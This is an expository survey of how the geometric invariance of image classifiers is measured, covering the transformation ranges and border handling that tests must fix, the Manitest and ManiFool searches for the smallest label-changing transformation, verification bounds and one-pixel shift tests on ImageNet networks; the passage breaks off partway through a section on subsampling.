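# Measuring the geometric invariance of image classifiers

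## What geometric invariance is and what a measurement must fix

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture to one category from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and researchers usually test them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as "golf ball" and "Tibetan terrier". The network computes a score for every category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. The scores are normally scaled to add up to one so that they can be treated as probabilities. Geometric invariance means that the label stays the same when someone shifts, rotates, scales or tilts the picture a little. People still recognise a golf ball after the camera has moved slightly, and users tend to assume that a classifier will too.

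Let x be a picture, f(x) the label the classifier gives it, and T a transformation. The set S contains the shifts, rotations, scalings or tilts that a test allows, within specified ranges. The classifier is invariant over S if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every picture x and every T in S. Equivariance is a different property, which applies to operations whose output has a spatial layout, such as those that produce a network's intermediate feature maps. An operation F is equivariant to shifts if shifting the picture shifts the output by the same amount, so that F(T(x)) = T(F(x)) for every picture x and every shift T.

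Researchers long assumed that convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, had this invariance. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so a shifted object should produce the same responses in a shifted place. Pooling layers then summarise neighbouring responses by their maximum or average, which should reduce the effect of small movements. Azulay and Weiss (2018) recall in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that Kunihiko Fukushima made this argument explicitly in the 1980s for the neocognitron, a forerunner of these networks. Researchers also expected invariance because developers usually train the network on random crops of each photograph, which show it the same object in many positions.

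Tests from 2015 on contradicted the assumption. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, searched for the smallest transformation that changes the label and found that slight combinations of shift, rotation and scaling were enough to change the labels standard convolutional networks gave to natural images. Azulay and Weiss shifted images by one pixel and found that the label changed in up to 30% of cases. They attributed this largely to subsampling, the step at which a network keeps only some of its responses. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found the same problem in models trained on billions of images, so more training data has not removed it.

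### Stability and accuracy

Invariance does not depend on whether a classifier's predictions are correct. A classifier that returns "dog" for every picture is invariant under any set of transformations, but it is useless. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) use this constant classifier to distinguish stability from robustness. A classifier is stable on an input if its prediction is the same for every allowed manipulation of that input, and robust if that prediction is also correct. The share of test inputs on which a classifier is robust therefore cannot exceed its accuracy, while the share on which it is stable can be anything up to 100%.

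The objection also applies to networks that people might use in practice. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, compared versions of a small vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. A version with a modified subsampling step kept its label under 100% of random whole-pixel shifts, compared with 83.7% for the unmodified network. However, its accuracy on ImageNet was 68.4%, compared with 70.4% for the unmodified network. Invariance figures should be reported with accuracy, because someone who saw only the invariance figures here would pick the network that makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

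Accuracy does not measure stability either. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) compares several measures, including the difference in accuracy before and after transforming the whole test set. If a rotation turns ten correct labels out of a hundred into wrong ones and ten wrong labels into correct ones, that difference is zero even though a fifth of the labels have changed.

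### Which transformations, and how far

A test should demand invariance only to transformations that don't change the correct label. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022) calls these "nuisance transformations". A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, and a classifier that still labeled it a 6 would be wrong. Tests therefore usually cover a small range of transformations. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels on 32-pixel-wide images and 24 pixels on ImageNet images.

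The range of transformations tested strongly affects the result. Shifman and Weiss found that the label predicted by ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, stayed the same under every shift of up to one pixel for 86% of pictures. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the figure was 70%. A claim that a network is "86% robust to translation" therefore cannot be interpreted without the maximum shift.

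### Values between the pixels

A shift by a whole number of pixels only moves existing values around. Most other transformations do not land on the grid. In the scheme of Engstrom and colleagues, a rotation by θ followed by a shift (δu, δv) sends the point (u, v), counted from the centre, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu  
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Rotating an image by 10 degrees moves a pixel 100 places to the side of the centre to a point about 98.5 places across and 17.4 places along the other axis. No pixel exists there, so the program must estimate values between grid points. The common method is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. If the point lies a fraction a of the way across and b of the way down between those pixels, the weights are (1−a)(1−b), a(1−b), (1−a)b and ab.

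This averaging blurs the image. A half-pixel shift turns the sharp edge 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 0.5, 1, so a label change after such a shift may come mostly from the blur rather than the movement. Michaeli and Soudry also use sinc interpolation, which treats the pixels as samples of a smooth signal, reconstructs that signal and samples it at the shifted points. This method suits mathematical guarantees, but it produces artefacts that natural photographs lack.

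Invariance to whole-pixel shifts does not guarantee invariance to fractional shifts. The network that kept its label under 100% of whole-pixel shifts kept it under only 87.5% of half-pixel shifts.

### What happens at the border

Shifting an image pushes some content off one edge and leaves a gap at the opposite edge. Researchers have filled this gap in several ways, each with a drawback.

| Kind of shift | What enters at the empty edge | Cost |
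|---|---|---|
| Cyclic shift | The pixels that left at the opposite edge | An unnatural seam, which no camera movement produces |
| Crop shift | New scene content, because the crop window moves over a larger picture | The two images no longer hold quite the same information |
| Black-canvas shift | Black, because a reduced picture moves over a larger black background | A smaller object and a hard frame, both unusual in training pictures |
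| Reflection | A mirror image of the content next to the edge | Invented content |

A simpler variant leaves the image at its full size and fills the gap with black. Fawzi and Frossard did this, as did Engstrom and colleagues in their main tests.

Cyclic shifts are useful for diagnosis because they create no border differences, so any label change comes from the network's own operations. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, point out that the small border differences between two crops grow from layer to layer and spread inwards until invariance is lost, even in a network with no subsampling. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, used cyclic shifts for experiments on small images to avoid this effect, and crop shifts for ImageNet because they match the usual training and test procedure more closely.

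Cyclic shifts seem less suitable than crop shifts for predicting how a classifier will behave with a real camera. A camera that turns slightly loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains one on the other, as in a crop shift. Shifman and Weiss tested a network whose design guarantees that whole-pixel cyclic shifts never change its output. When they applied one-pixel crop shifts, at least one shift changed the network's label on almost 3% of pictures. The figure for ResNet-50 was 14%, so the design clearly helps, but it doesn't guarantee invariance to crop shifts.

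A classifier should not be perfectly invariant to crop shifts on every possible picture. Suppose a wide photograph has a dog at the left and a cat at the right, and a crop window slides from the dog to the cat one pixel at a time. A useful classifier must change its label at some one-pixel shift along the way. Shifman and Weiss deal with this by keeping only pictures whose main object stays inside every crop.

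Accuracy also depends on whether the network was trained with the same filling. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks with black filling and tested them with reflection, and vice versa, and accuracy fell significantly in both cases. Some of what a test records as sensitivity to movement may therefore be sensitivity to an unfamiliar border. Michaeli and Soudry found that the choice of protocol can also change how networks rank. Of three publicly available transformers that they added for comparison, the plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under crop shifts of up to six pixels. Under bilinear shifts of up to one pixel, it did better than the other two, which mix in convolutions or other local structure. The two tests differ in distance, border and interpolation, so the result does not show which of these caused the change in ranking.

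### Labels, scores or features

The simplest measure is a label change, which occurs when the transformed image gets a different label from the original, whether or not either label is correct. This measure ignores how much the scores changed. If "otter" leads "beaver" by 0.41 to 0.40, a tiny shift in the scores can change the label, and that counts the same as a fall in the "otter" score from 0.95 to 0.10. Azulay and Weiss therefore also report the average change in the top category's score. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, decided against using scores directly because networks differ in calibration, which is how closely their scores match how often they are right. An overconfident network could show larger score changes without making more mistakes.

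A third possibility is to compare features, the several hundred or more numbers from which the network computes its scores. Other programs often take these features as input. Identical features guarantee an identical label, but features can change a good deal while the label stays the same. Shifman and Weiss identified the other image of the same category with the most similar features, before and after a random one-pixel crop shift. For ResNet-50, the most similar image stayed the same in 76% of cases, and the label in 94.5%.

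### From many outcomes to one number

After these choices a test still has a long list of outcomes, one for each picture and each transformation. It first has to combine them over the transformations of a single picture. The failure fraction p(x) is the share of the transformation set under which the classifier fails on picture x. With a label change as the failure,

p(x) = (number of T in S with f(T(x)) ≠ f(x)) / (number of T in S).

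When S is continuous, as with all angles up to 30 degrees, p(x) is the probability of failure for a random draw from S.

The second step combines the values of p(x) across pictures. An average-case measurement takes their mean, which is the chance that a random transformation of a random picture changes the label. Consistency is one minus this mean. A worst-case measurement takes the share of pictures with p(x) > 0, meaning that at least one allowed transformation changes the label.

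Take three pictures and ten allowed shifts:

| Picture | Shifts that change the label | p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | none | 0 |
| Terrier | number 4 | 0.1 |
| Otter | numbers 1, 2, 5, 7 and 9 | 0.5 |

The mean of p(x) is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2, so the average-case failure rate is 20% and consistency is 80%. Two of the three pictures have p(x) > 0, so the worst-case failure rate for the same thirty outcomes is 67%.

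The worst-case figure of 67% comes from choosing the worst shift separately for each picture, then averaging over the pictures. Choosing the one worst shift for the whole collection would give 33%, because no single shift in the table harms more than one picture.

The same gap appears in real systems. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested models that process both images and text with questions about pictures, shifting the pictures cyclically by up to 16 pixels. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, changed its answer for 8% of the shifted copies, and 19% of the pictures had at least one copy with a changed answer. These models are not plain classifiers, but the questions had short fixed answers and the arithmetic is the same.

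Failure can also mean a wrong label, f(T(x)) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. One minus the mean of p(x) is then the accuracy under random transformations, and the share of pictures with p(x) = 0 is the accuracy under the worst transformation. Engstrom and colleagues plotted this version of p(x) for pictures that the classifier labeled correctly before any transformation. For most of these pictures, only a few combinations of shift and rotation produced a wrong label, but for a significant fraction, at least 20% of the combinations did.

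Papers use "consistency" for more than one quantity. Zhang compares two random shifts of a picture with each other rather than with the original. If the shifts of a picture produce only two labels, and a fraction p of them produces the second, two independent draws disagree with probability 2p(1−p). For p = 0.1 that is 18%, whereas comparing shifts with the original would give 10% if the original has the more common label.

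The worst-case figure is also hard to measure in practice because, although one failing transformation proves that p(x) > 0, no finite number of successes proves that p(x) = 0 over a continuous range. Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 combinations per picture (five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles), and a harmful angle could still lie between two of the 31. The measured share of failing pictures is therefore a lower bound on the true share.

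## The smallest transformation that changes the label

The result of testing a classifier over a fixed range of transformations depends on the range. Another approach is to find the smallest transformation that changes the label. A classifier that keeps the label "otter" until the picture is rotated by 25 degrees is more invariant on that picture than one that switches to "beaver" at 5 degrees. Fawzi and Frossard based Manitest on this idea. Earlier methods covered only one kind of transformation, one type of classifier, or simple images such as wave patterns. Manitest handles combinations of shifts, rotations and scalings, and works with any classifier because it needs only the labels.

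For a picture x, Manitest looks for

Δ(x) = min d(T) / ‖x‖, taken over all T with f(T(x)) ≠ f(x).

For a picture x, Δ(x) is the smallest distance d(T) among the transformations T that change its label, divided by the norm ‖x‖. The distance d(T) measures how far T is from the identity, which leaves the picture unchanged, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Because of the division, a picture and a copy at half the brightness have the same Δ if their labels change at the same transformation. The classifier's invariance score is the average of Δ(x) over a sample of pictures, and a higher score means more invariance. A classifier that always returns "dog" has an infinite score, because no transformation changes its label.

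### Distance as the length of a path

For rotations alone, d(T) could be the angle. Combinations of shifts and rotations are harder to measure. For example, it is unclear whether a 3-pixel shift with a 2-degree rotation is smaller or larger than a 1-pixel shift with a 10-degree rotation. Adding the two requires a conversion rate between pixels and degrees, and any fixed rate would be arbitrary.

An obvious alternative is the pixel distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the original and transformed images. This puts shifts, rotations and scalings in a common unit, but it no longer reflects how far an object has moved once the object has left its old position. For example, if a bar 4 pixels wide with brightness 1 moves 4 pixels along a line with brightness 0, eight pixels change by 1 and the distance is √8 ≈ 2.83. A move of 8 pixels gives the same distance,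 so a classifier that tolerates nearly 8 pixels of movement would score no better than one that tolerates 4.

Fawzi and Frossard instead measure the length of the path by adding up the small changes along it. Each one-pixel move darkens one pixel and lights another, which adds √2 ≈ 1.41 to the length.

| Move of the bar | Pixel distance | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 pixels | 2.00 | 2.83 |
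| 4 pixels | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 8 pixels | 2.83 | 11.3 |

The bar has a norm of 2, so the normalised distances are 2.83 after 4 pixels and 5.66 after 8.

Every picture along the path must be a transformed version of the original. The straight line that pixel distance measures does not meet this condition, because the picture halfway along it shows two faint bars, one in the old place and one in the new, and no shift produces such a picture. Several paths usually lead to the same transformed picture, such as turning then shifting or shifting then turning, and d(T) is the length of the shortest. This is a geodesic distance, like the distance between two cities along the Earth's surface rather than through its interior.

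Computing the length requires the cost of a small step. For rotations, let x_θ be the picture turned by θ. A further small turn dθ changes the pixels by about ‖∂x_θ/∂θ‖ dθ, so a turn from 0 to θ has the length

L = ∫₀^θ √G(t) dt, with G(t) = ‖∂x_t/∂t‖².

G is a Riemannian metric, a rule that gives the length of a small step at each point. G is zero for a disc in the centre of the picture, because turning the disc changes nothing. G is large for a picture with sharp detail far from the centre, so a turn of 5 degrees counts as a long move.

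With a scale a and an angle θ, G becomes a 2×2 matrix and a small step costs

√(G₁₁ da² + 2G₁₂ da dθ + G₂₂ dθ²).

G₁₁ and G₂₂ measure how strongly scaling and rotation, respectively, change the pixels, and G₁₂ measures how much the two change the same pixels in the same way. The amount of scaling that counts as equal to a given rotation therefore depends on the image.

### Searching outward from the original

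Manitest lays a grid over the parameters and runs Fast Marching, an algorithm that computes distances from a starting point in increasing order:

1. Set the distance to zero at the identity and to infinity at every other grid point.
2. Among the points whose distance is still provisional, pick the one with the smallest distance and make that distance final.
3. Apply this transformation to the picture and run the classifier. If the label differs from the original label, stop and divide the distance by ‖x‖ to get Δ(x).
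4. Otherwise recompute the distances of the neighbouring points, keep each new value that is smaller than the old one, and go back to step 2.

The search moves outward from the identity in order of distance, so the first label change it finds is the nearest one on the grid. Fast Marching resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes through a network, but Dijkstra's routes must follow the network's links. On a grid with only horizontal and vertical links, a trip of 3 steps across and 4 steps up has length 7. Fast Marching also considers paths that cut across the triangles between neighbouring points, which brings its estimate close to the true length of 5.

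Fawzi and Frossard used grid steps of half a pixel for shifts, π/20 radians (9 degrees) for rotations and 0.1 for scale. They capped the search at 50,000 iterations, but it found a label change for every picture before reaching the cap.

### What Manitest found

The main comparison tested four classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images 28 pixels wide. Two were support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of classifier: a linear SVM, whose boundary between categories is flat, and an RBF-SVM, whose boundary can curve. The third was a convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional layers. The fourth was a scattering network, which uses fixed wavelet filters instead of learned ones so that small deformations have little effect on its output.

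| | Linear SVM | RBF-SVM | CNN | Scattering network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Score, shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Score, scalings and rotations | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Score, all three combined | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The CNN and the scattering network have almost the same test error, but the scattering network's score for shifts is about a quarter higher. The CNN scores higher for scalings and rotations, though only by 0.1. A single score for "geometric invariance" would not show this reversal. The bottom row has the lowest score in every column, as it should, because a search over all three kinds of transformation can still use a pure shift. The smallest transformation that changes the label therefore can't be larger than the smallest shift that does.

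Fawzi and Frossard also mapped the results for one image of a 4 over all scales and angles. A slight scaling changed the linear SVM's label. The labels from the CNN and the scattering network stayed the same over a wide range of scales but only a moderate range of angles.

Data augmentation, adding randomly transformed copies of the images to the training set, raised the scores considerably. The copies had shifts of up to 3 pixels, scale factors between 0.7 and 1.3, and rotations of up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The RBF-SVM's score for the three transformations combined rose by around 50%, which put it above the CNN's and close to the scattering network's. This shows that a classifier with no built-in treatment of movement can learn a good deal of invariance from examples. It doesn't show that the RBF-SVM is the better design, because the CNN in this comparison was trained without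 augmentation.

Fawzi and Frossard trained networks with one, two and three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a set of natural images 32 pixels wide in ten categories. Test error fell from 35.6% with one layer to 25.0% with two and 22.7% with three. The invariance score rose with each layer for all three transformation sets. It rose strongly between two and three layers, even though the error fell by only 2.3 percentage points. Each added layer also came with another pooling step, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of depth and pooling.

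The three-layer network was still fragile. For pictures with average or lower scores, the smallest transformation that changes the label leaves the picture looking almost identical to the original. The difference is obvious in the highest-scoring pictures, but a person would probably still recognise the object.

### ManiFool

Fast Marching becomes slow when the transformation set has many parameters. If the search covers five grid steps in either direction, each parameter takes 11 values, so two parameters give 121 grid points, four give 14,641 and six give about 1.8 million. The classifier has to run at each point. Fawzi and Frossard considered this amount of computation acceptable for up to six parameters, the number in an affine transformation (shift, rotation, shear and separate scaling in two directions). *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations* (Kanbak, 2017)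 found Manitest too slow for affine transformations even on MNIST.

*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaced the search in all directions with one that moves toward the nearest label change. Its algorithm, ManiFool, uses the gradient of the network's scores, so it needs access to the network's internals, which Manitest does not.

ManiFool takes one rival category at a time. Let g(x) be the lead of the original category, its score minus the rival's score. The gradient ∇g gives, for every pixel, how fast the lead grows as that pixel gets brighter. Changing the pixels directly against the gradient would shrink the lead fastest, but the result would be the original picture with noise on it rather than a rotated or shifted picture. ManiFool therefore projects the gradient onto the changes that the allowed transformations can produce:

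u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ ∇g

The matrix J has one column for each parameter, showing how every pixel changes when that parameter increases slightly. The vector u is the combination of small shifts, rotations and scalings whose effect on the pixels is closest to −∇g.

The bar from the earlier example illustrates the projection. Suppose the lead falls by 0.1 for each unit of brightness removed from the bar's leftmost pixel, and by 0.3 for each unit added to the pixel just to the right of the bar. Moving the bar to the right does both, so the lead falls by about 0.4 per pixel of movement, and ManiFool moves the bar that way. Changing the brightness in the middle of the bar might also reduce the lead, but a small shift leaves those pixels unchanged, so the projection drops that part of the gradient.

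ManiFool then chooses the step length that reduces the lead most and adds a fraction of the previous step as momentum, which makes it less likely to get stuck. The vector u describes a small linear change, which the algorithm converts into a transformation with a matrix exponential. It transforms the picture, checks the label and repeats until the label changes. It does this for each rival category and keeps the smallest transformation it finds. With 1,000 categories that would take too long, so ManiFool tries only the rivals with the highest scores on the original picture.

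Measuring the size of the resulting transformation with Fast Marching would again take a lot of computation, so Kanbak and colleagues instead follow the direct path from the original image to the transformed one in small steps and add up the pixel distances. They compared this shortcut with Fast Marching on 200 MNIST images, with three random shifts each. The shortcut gave distances about 0.11 lower on an average of 2.52, and the correlation between the two methods was 0.9988. This agreement is close enough for comparing networks, although the check covered only shifts.

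Kanbak and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a two-layer CNN and 1,000 MNIST images, and measured all distances by the direct path.

| Transformation set | Parameters | ManiFool score | Time per picture | Manitest score | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 2 | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Shift, rotation | 3 | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
| Shift, scaling | 3 | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
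| Shift, rotation, scaling | 4 | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

ManiFool offers no advantage for shifts alone, since it takes as long as Manitest and gives a score 9% higher. For transformations with four parameters, ManiFool is more than nine times faster than Manitest, and their scores differ by less than 1%.

This speed allowed Kanbak and colleagues to test networks trained on ImageNet, using 5,000 validation pictures. An affine transformation too small to notice changed the label that AlexNet, a network from 2012, gave to one picture from "sorrel", a type of horse, to "basset", a type of dog. Within each family of networks, the score rose with the number of layers. Across families it did not. ResNet-18 is deeper than VGG-16 but had a lower score, and VGG-16 has more parameters than ResNet-50 but also had a lower score. Depth therefore does not explain the differences by itself. The deeper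 networks of a family also tend to be more accurate: in Kanbak's experiments, ImageNet error fell from 30.24% for ResNet-18 to 23.85% for ResNet-50. (Kanbak and colleagues also defined a score for random transformations, which ranked some networks differently.)

### How close the scores are to the true minimum

Both algorithms find a transformation that changes the label, but a smaller one may exist, so the size of the one they find is an upper estimate of the minimum. The approximate distance formulas add a separate error, which can make the estimate too high or too low. How far the estimate is from the true minimum depends on the algorithm.

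Manitest can miss label changes between grid points. Its coarse rotation step of 9 degrees moves a point at the edge of an MNIST picture, 14 pixels from the centre, by about 2.2 pixels, more than four times the step for shifts. Manitest would miss a failure at 4 degrees if the network recovered by 9. Kanbak found pictures on which ManiFool reached a smaller transformation than Manitest, generally because that transformation lay off the grid. The difference of less than 1% with four parameters therefore doesn't mean that ManiFool came within 1% of the true minimum, since part of the agreement could come from Manitest's own error.

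A finer grid does not guarantee correct distances. Fast Marching provably converges to them as the grid step shrinks if a step changes the picture equally in every direction. But for most pictures, turning changes the pixels much more or much less than scaling does. Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge that their metrics are more uneven than the known guarantees allow, but report that the unevenness is generally modest near the identity transformation and that the distances are accurate in practice when the step is small enough.

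ManiFool has a different weakness, which is that it follows the local slope and can reach a dead end. In the early version that Kanbak tested, the search found a label-changing shift for only 60.7% of MNIST pictures, against 96% for combinations of shift, rotation and scaling. Kanbak's thesis also describes a second algorithm, which adds noise to the picture until the label changes and then looks for the shift that comes closest to the noisy picture. It found label-changing shifts for 99.9% of the pictures, so such shifts existed for nearly all of them, though the ones it found were larger on average. The early ManiFool could also switch back and forth between two rival categories without making progress. The later version prevents this by treating each rival separately, and it uses momentum to counter dead ends.

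Engstrom and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how close ManiFool comes to the true minimum. They plotted the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is, against shift and angle, and found many separate peaks, most of them low. The angles that cause errors also come in separate bands, so a picture might fail at −4 degrees while the slope at zero leads the search towards a failure at +20 degrees. In their test on a standard ImageNet network, a gradient search of 200 steps reduced accuracy to 63.12%, whereas trying every point of a grid reduced it to 31.42%. The gradient search missed a harmful transformation for about a third of all pictures.

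Their gradient search differed from ManiFool. It took steps of a fixed size from a random starting point and tried to raise the loss within an allowed range of shifts and angles. ManiFool starts from the original picture, adapts its step length and makes a separate attempt for each rival class. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) gives a reason not to dismiss gradient searches. It combined several kinds of change to a picture, and a gradient search with five starting points and ten steps caused more errors than a grid while using much less computation. With K values for each of N parameters, a grid needs K^N trials, so in practice it must be coarse when N is large. Repeated starts seem to matter a good deal, and ManiFool always starts from the same point.

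The direct evidence on ManiFool's error comes from MNIST, where its scores were 1% to 9% above Manitest's. Manitest is too slow to run the same check on the ImageNet networks, so their ManiFool scores are best read as upper estimates with an unknown error. If the error were similar for all networks, the ranking would still hold, but the search could get stuck more often on a network with a more rugged loss, which would make that network's score too high.

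### What a score of 1.7 means

Engstrom and colleagues also object that the geodesic distance is harder to interpret than a range of angles and pixels. For the bar 4 pixels wide, each pixel of movement adds 0.71 to the normalised distance, so a score of 1.7 corresponds to a shift of 2.4 pixels. A bar 1 pixel wide has a norm of 1 and each pixel of movement adds 1.41, so the same score corresponds to 1.2 pixels. Because the conversion depends on the picture, nobody can convert an average over many pictures back into pixels or degrees.

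The background also affects the score. Suppose the wide bar is on a line 28 pixels long, with a grey background half as bright as the bar. The contrast halves and the norm rises from 2 to 3.16, so, ignoring the border, the normalised distance of a 4-pixel move falls from 2.83 to 0.89. A classifier that changes its label at the same shift gets less than a third of its previous score.

This weakens comparisons between datasets. Fawzi and Frossard note that scores on CIFAR-10 are generally much smaller than on MNIST and suggest that invariance is harder to achieve there. That may well be true, but the normalisation alone could account for part of the gap, because photographs rarely have the black background of MNIST digits. Manitest's black filling at the border could account for more, because it is invisible next to an MNIST digit but adds a dark strip to a photograph. Comparisons between classifiers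 on the same pictures do not have these problems.

The score also has no value that represents perfect invariance. A 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, so even a perfect classifier has a finite Δ(x) for an image of a 6. Neither algorithm limits the search to transformations that preserve the correct label, so a very high score could mean that a classifier keeps the same label after the correct one has changed.

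### Later measures in degrees and pixels

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, returned to ordinary units by treating each kind of transformation separately. There are finitely many whole-pixel shifts, so they tested every one and found the exact minimum. On MNIST, the smallest shift that changed the label of a small convolutional network averaged 4.9 pixels, and the computation took under half a second. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the averages ranged from 2.8 to 4.5 pixels.

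Any grid of rotations leaves some angles untested. Mohapatra and colleagues added a lower limit, an angle below which the label provably cannot change. Their method, Semantify-NN, writes the rotation as extra layers in front of the network, so that the only input is the angle. A verifier, which calculates bounds on a network's outputs over a range of inputs, then checks whether the original category keeps the highest score throughout an interval of angles.

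The verifier fails on large intervals of rotation because, to certify a set of rotated pictures in one pass, it must also certify every weighted average of them, and the average of a digit at two very different angles can look like another digit. For one CIFAR-10 network, a single pass certified only 0.006 degrees on average. With half-degree intervals, each divided into 100 parts, the average for that network rose to 14.81 degrees.

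| Network | Label provably stable up to | Smallest label-changing angle found on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 43.33° | 48.00° |
| MNIST, fully connected | 46.24° | 51.42° |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 31.53° | 33.43° |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 14.81° | 37.53° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 10.65° | 30.81° |

The true averages lie between the two columns. For traffic signs the gap is under 2 degrees, so the measurement is nearly exact, but for CIFAR-10 it is more than 20 degrees, so the result gives little information about where the label changes. The angles also overstate how robust the classifiers are, because Mohapatra and colleagues tested for a change to one randomly chosen rival category per picture. A smaller rotation is usually enough if a change to any other category counts.

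The images that a range of shifts, angles and scales can produce form a strongly curved set, which verifiers usually replace with a larger set of simpler shape. To narrow the gap between the two sets, *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) fits a tighter shape around the curved set, with boundaries made of several straight pieces. This kind of method tests whether it can prove that the label stays the same throughout a given range. Repeating the test with larger and smaller ranges gives a lower limit on the smallest transformation that changes the label.

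*Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness* (2019) applied ManiFool to photographs of skin lesions and to mammograms. It also tested networks on images randomly transformed to set geodesic distances from the original.

Research from 2026 also looks for the smallest change that alters the label, but measures it in other spaces. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that turn both pictures and text labels into vectors and choose the label whose vector is closest to the picture's. The method represents a gradual change to the picture as an arc in the space of these vectors. The original label's lead over a rival is then A cos φ + B sin φ + C, where φ is the extent of the change, and the label can change only where such a lead reaches zero. With A = 0.05, B = −0.10 and C = 0, that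 happens at φ = 26.6 degrees. The formula gives this angle without a search, which avoids errors from a coarse grid or a search that gets stuck. However, the result applies only to the arc, and φ is an angle between vectors, not a camera angle. How well it describes a real rotation depends on how closely the vectors of the rotated pictures follow the arc.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies robustness to geometric changes in the latent space of an image generator, the space of numbers from which the generator produces its pictures. It adds random noise to those numbers, and the guarantee covers the classifier's smoothed answer over the noisy versions. A distance in latent space is at least as hard to convert into degrees as Manitest's score.

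*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) comes closest to Manitest's distance. It also looks for short paths to a picture with a different label, but measures their length by changes in the features of a robustly trained network instead of changes in pixel values. In its experiments, methods based on pixel distance tended to produce implausible pictures or adversarial ones, where the label changes without a matching change in what the picture shows. The paths may alter the picture's content freely, so their length does not measure geometric invariance. A version of Manitest with the same feature-based distance would at least not depend on background brightness, provided that the features don't depend on it either.

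## Changes of prediction under one-pixel shifts

A test can fix the transformation in advance and count how often the label changes, instead of searching for the smallest transformation that changes it. The usual choice is a shift of one pixel. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the standard input size for ImageNet networks, this moves the object by less than half a percent of the width, and people can hardly tell the two pictures apart. The test runs the classifier twice per picture and needs no access to its internals. The result is a percentage, which is easier to interpret than Manitest's score.

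### The measures

Azulay and Weiss place a picture at a random position, move it by one pixel and compare the two outputs. Let x be the picture in the first position, T(x) the picture one pixel further on, c the label of x, and p_c the score of that category. Their two measures are

P(top-1 change) = share of pictures with f(T(x)) ≠ f(x)

mean absolute change = average of |p_c(T(x)) − p_c(x)|

The mean absolute change includes changes in score that don't change the predicted label. Suppose the score for "otter" falls from 0.95 to 0.55 after the shift but is still the highest. The first measure records no change, but the score has fallen by 0.40, and a program that acts only on scores above 0.9 would no longer act on this prediction. Reporting both measures helps distinguish networks with many near-ties between labels from networks whose scores change by large amounts.

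Consistency, as Zhang measures it, compares two random shifts T₁ and T₂ of the same picture:

consistency = share of cases with f(T₁(x)) = f(T₂(x))

One minus consistency is usually higher than the rate at which predictions change under a one-pixel shift, because the two crops (for ImageNet) or cyclic shifts (for CIFAR-10) can be many pixels apart.

### How often one pixel changes the label

Azulay and Weiss tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with four protocols. The first shifted the crop, and the second shifted a reduced picture on a black canvas. The third filled the black area by inpainting, which extends the picture's content. The fourth changed the size of the reduced picture by one pixel instead of moving it.

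In some of the black-canvas tests, the label changed in nearly 30% of cases. ResNet-50 gave these results for the copies distributed with two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras:

| Copy of ResNet-50 | Crop shifts | Black-canvas shifts |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| Keras | 14% | 29% |

With 1,000 pictures, the margin of error on the 6.1% is about ±1.5 percentage points, so chance does not explain these differences. The crop figure also agrees with a later measurement by Shifman and Weiss, in which ResNet-50 changed its label under 5.5% of random one-pixel crop shifts.

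The protocol triples the PyTorch figure and doubles the Keras one. The two copies differ by almost as much, even though they share an architecture, so a comparison between two architectures may be unreliable if it uses only one trained copy of each.

### Subsampling and aliasing

If a network computed a response at every position and then added them all up (global pooling), the sum would stay the same when the image shifts, ignoring the border. Subsampling breaks this invariance because the network keeps only some of the responses, such as every second one.

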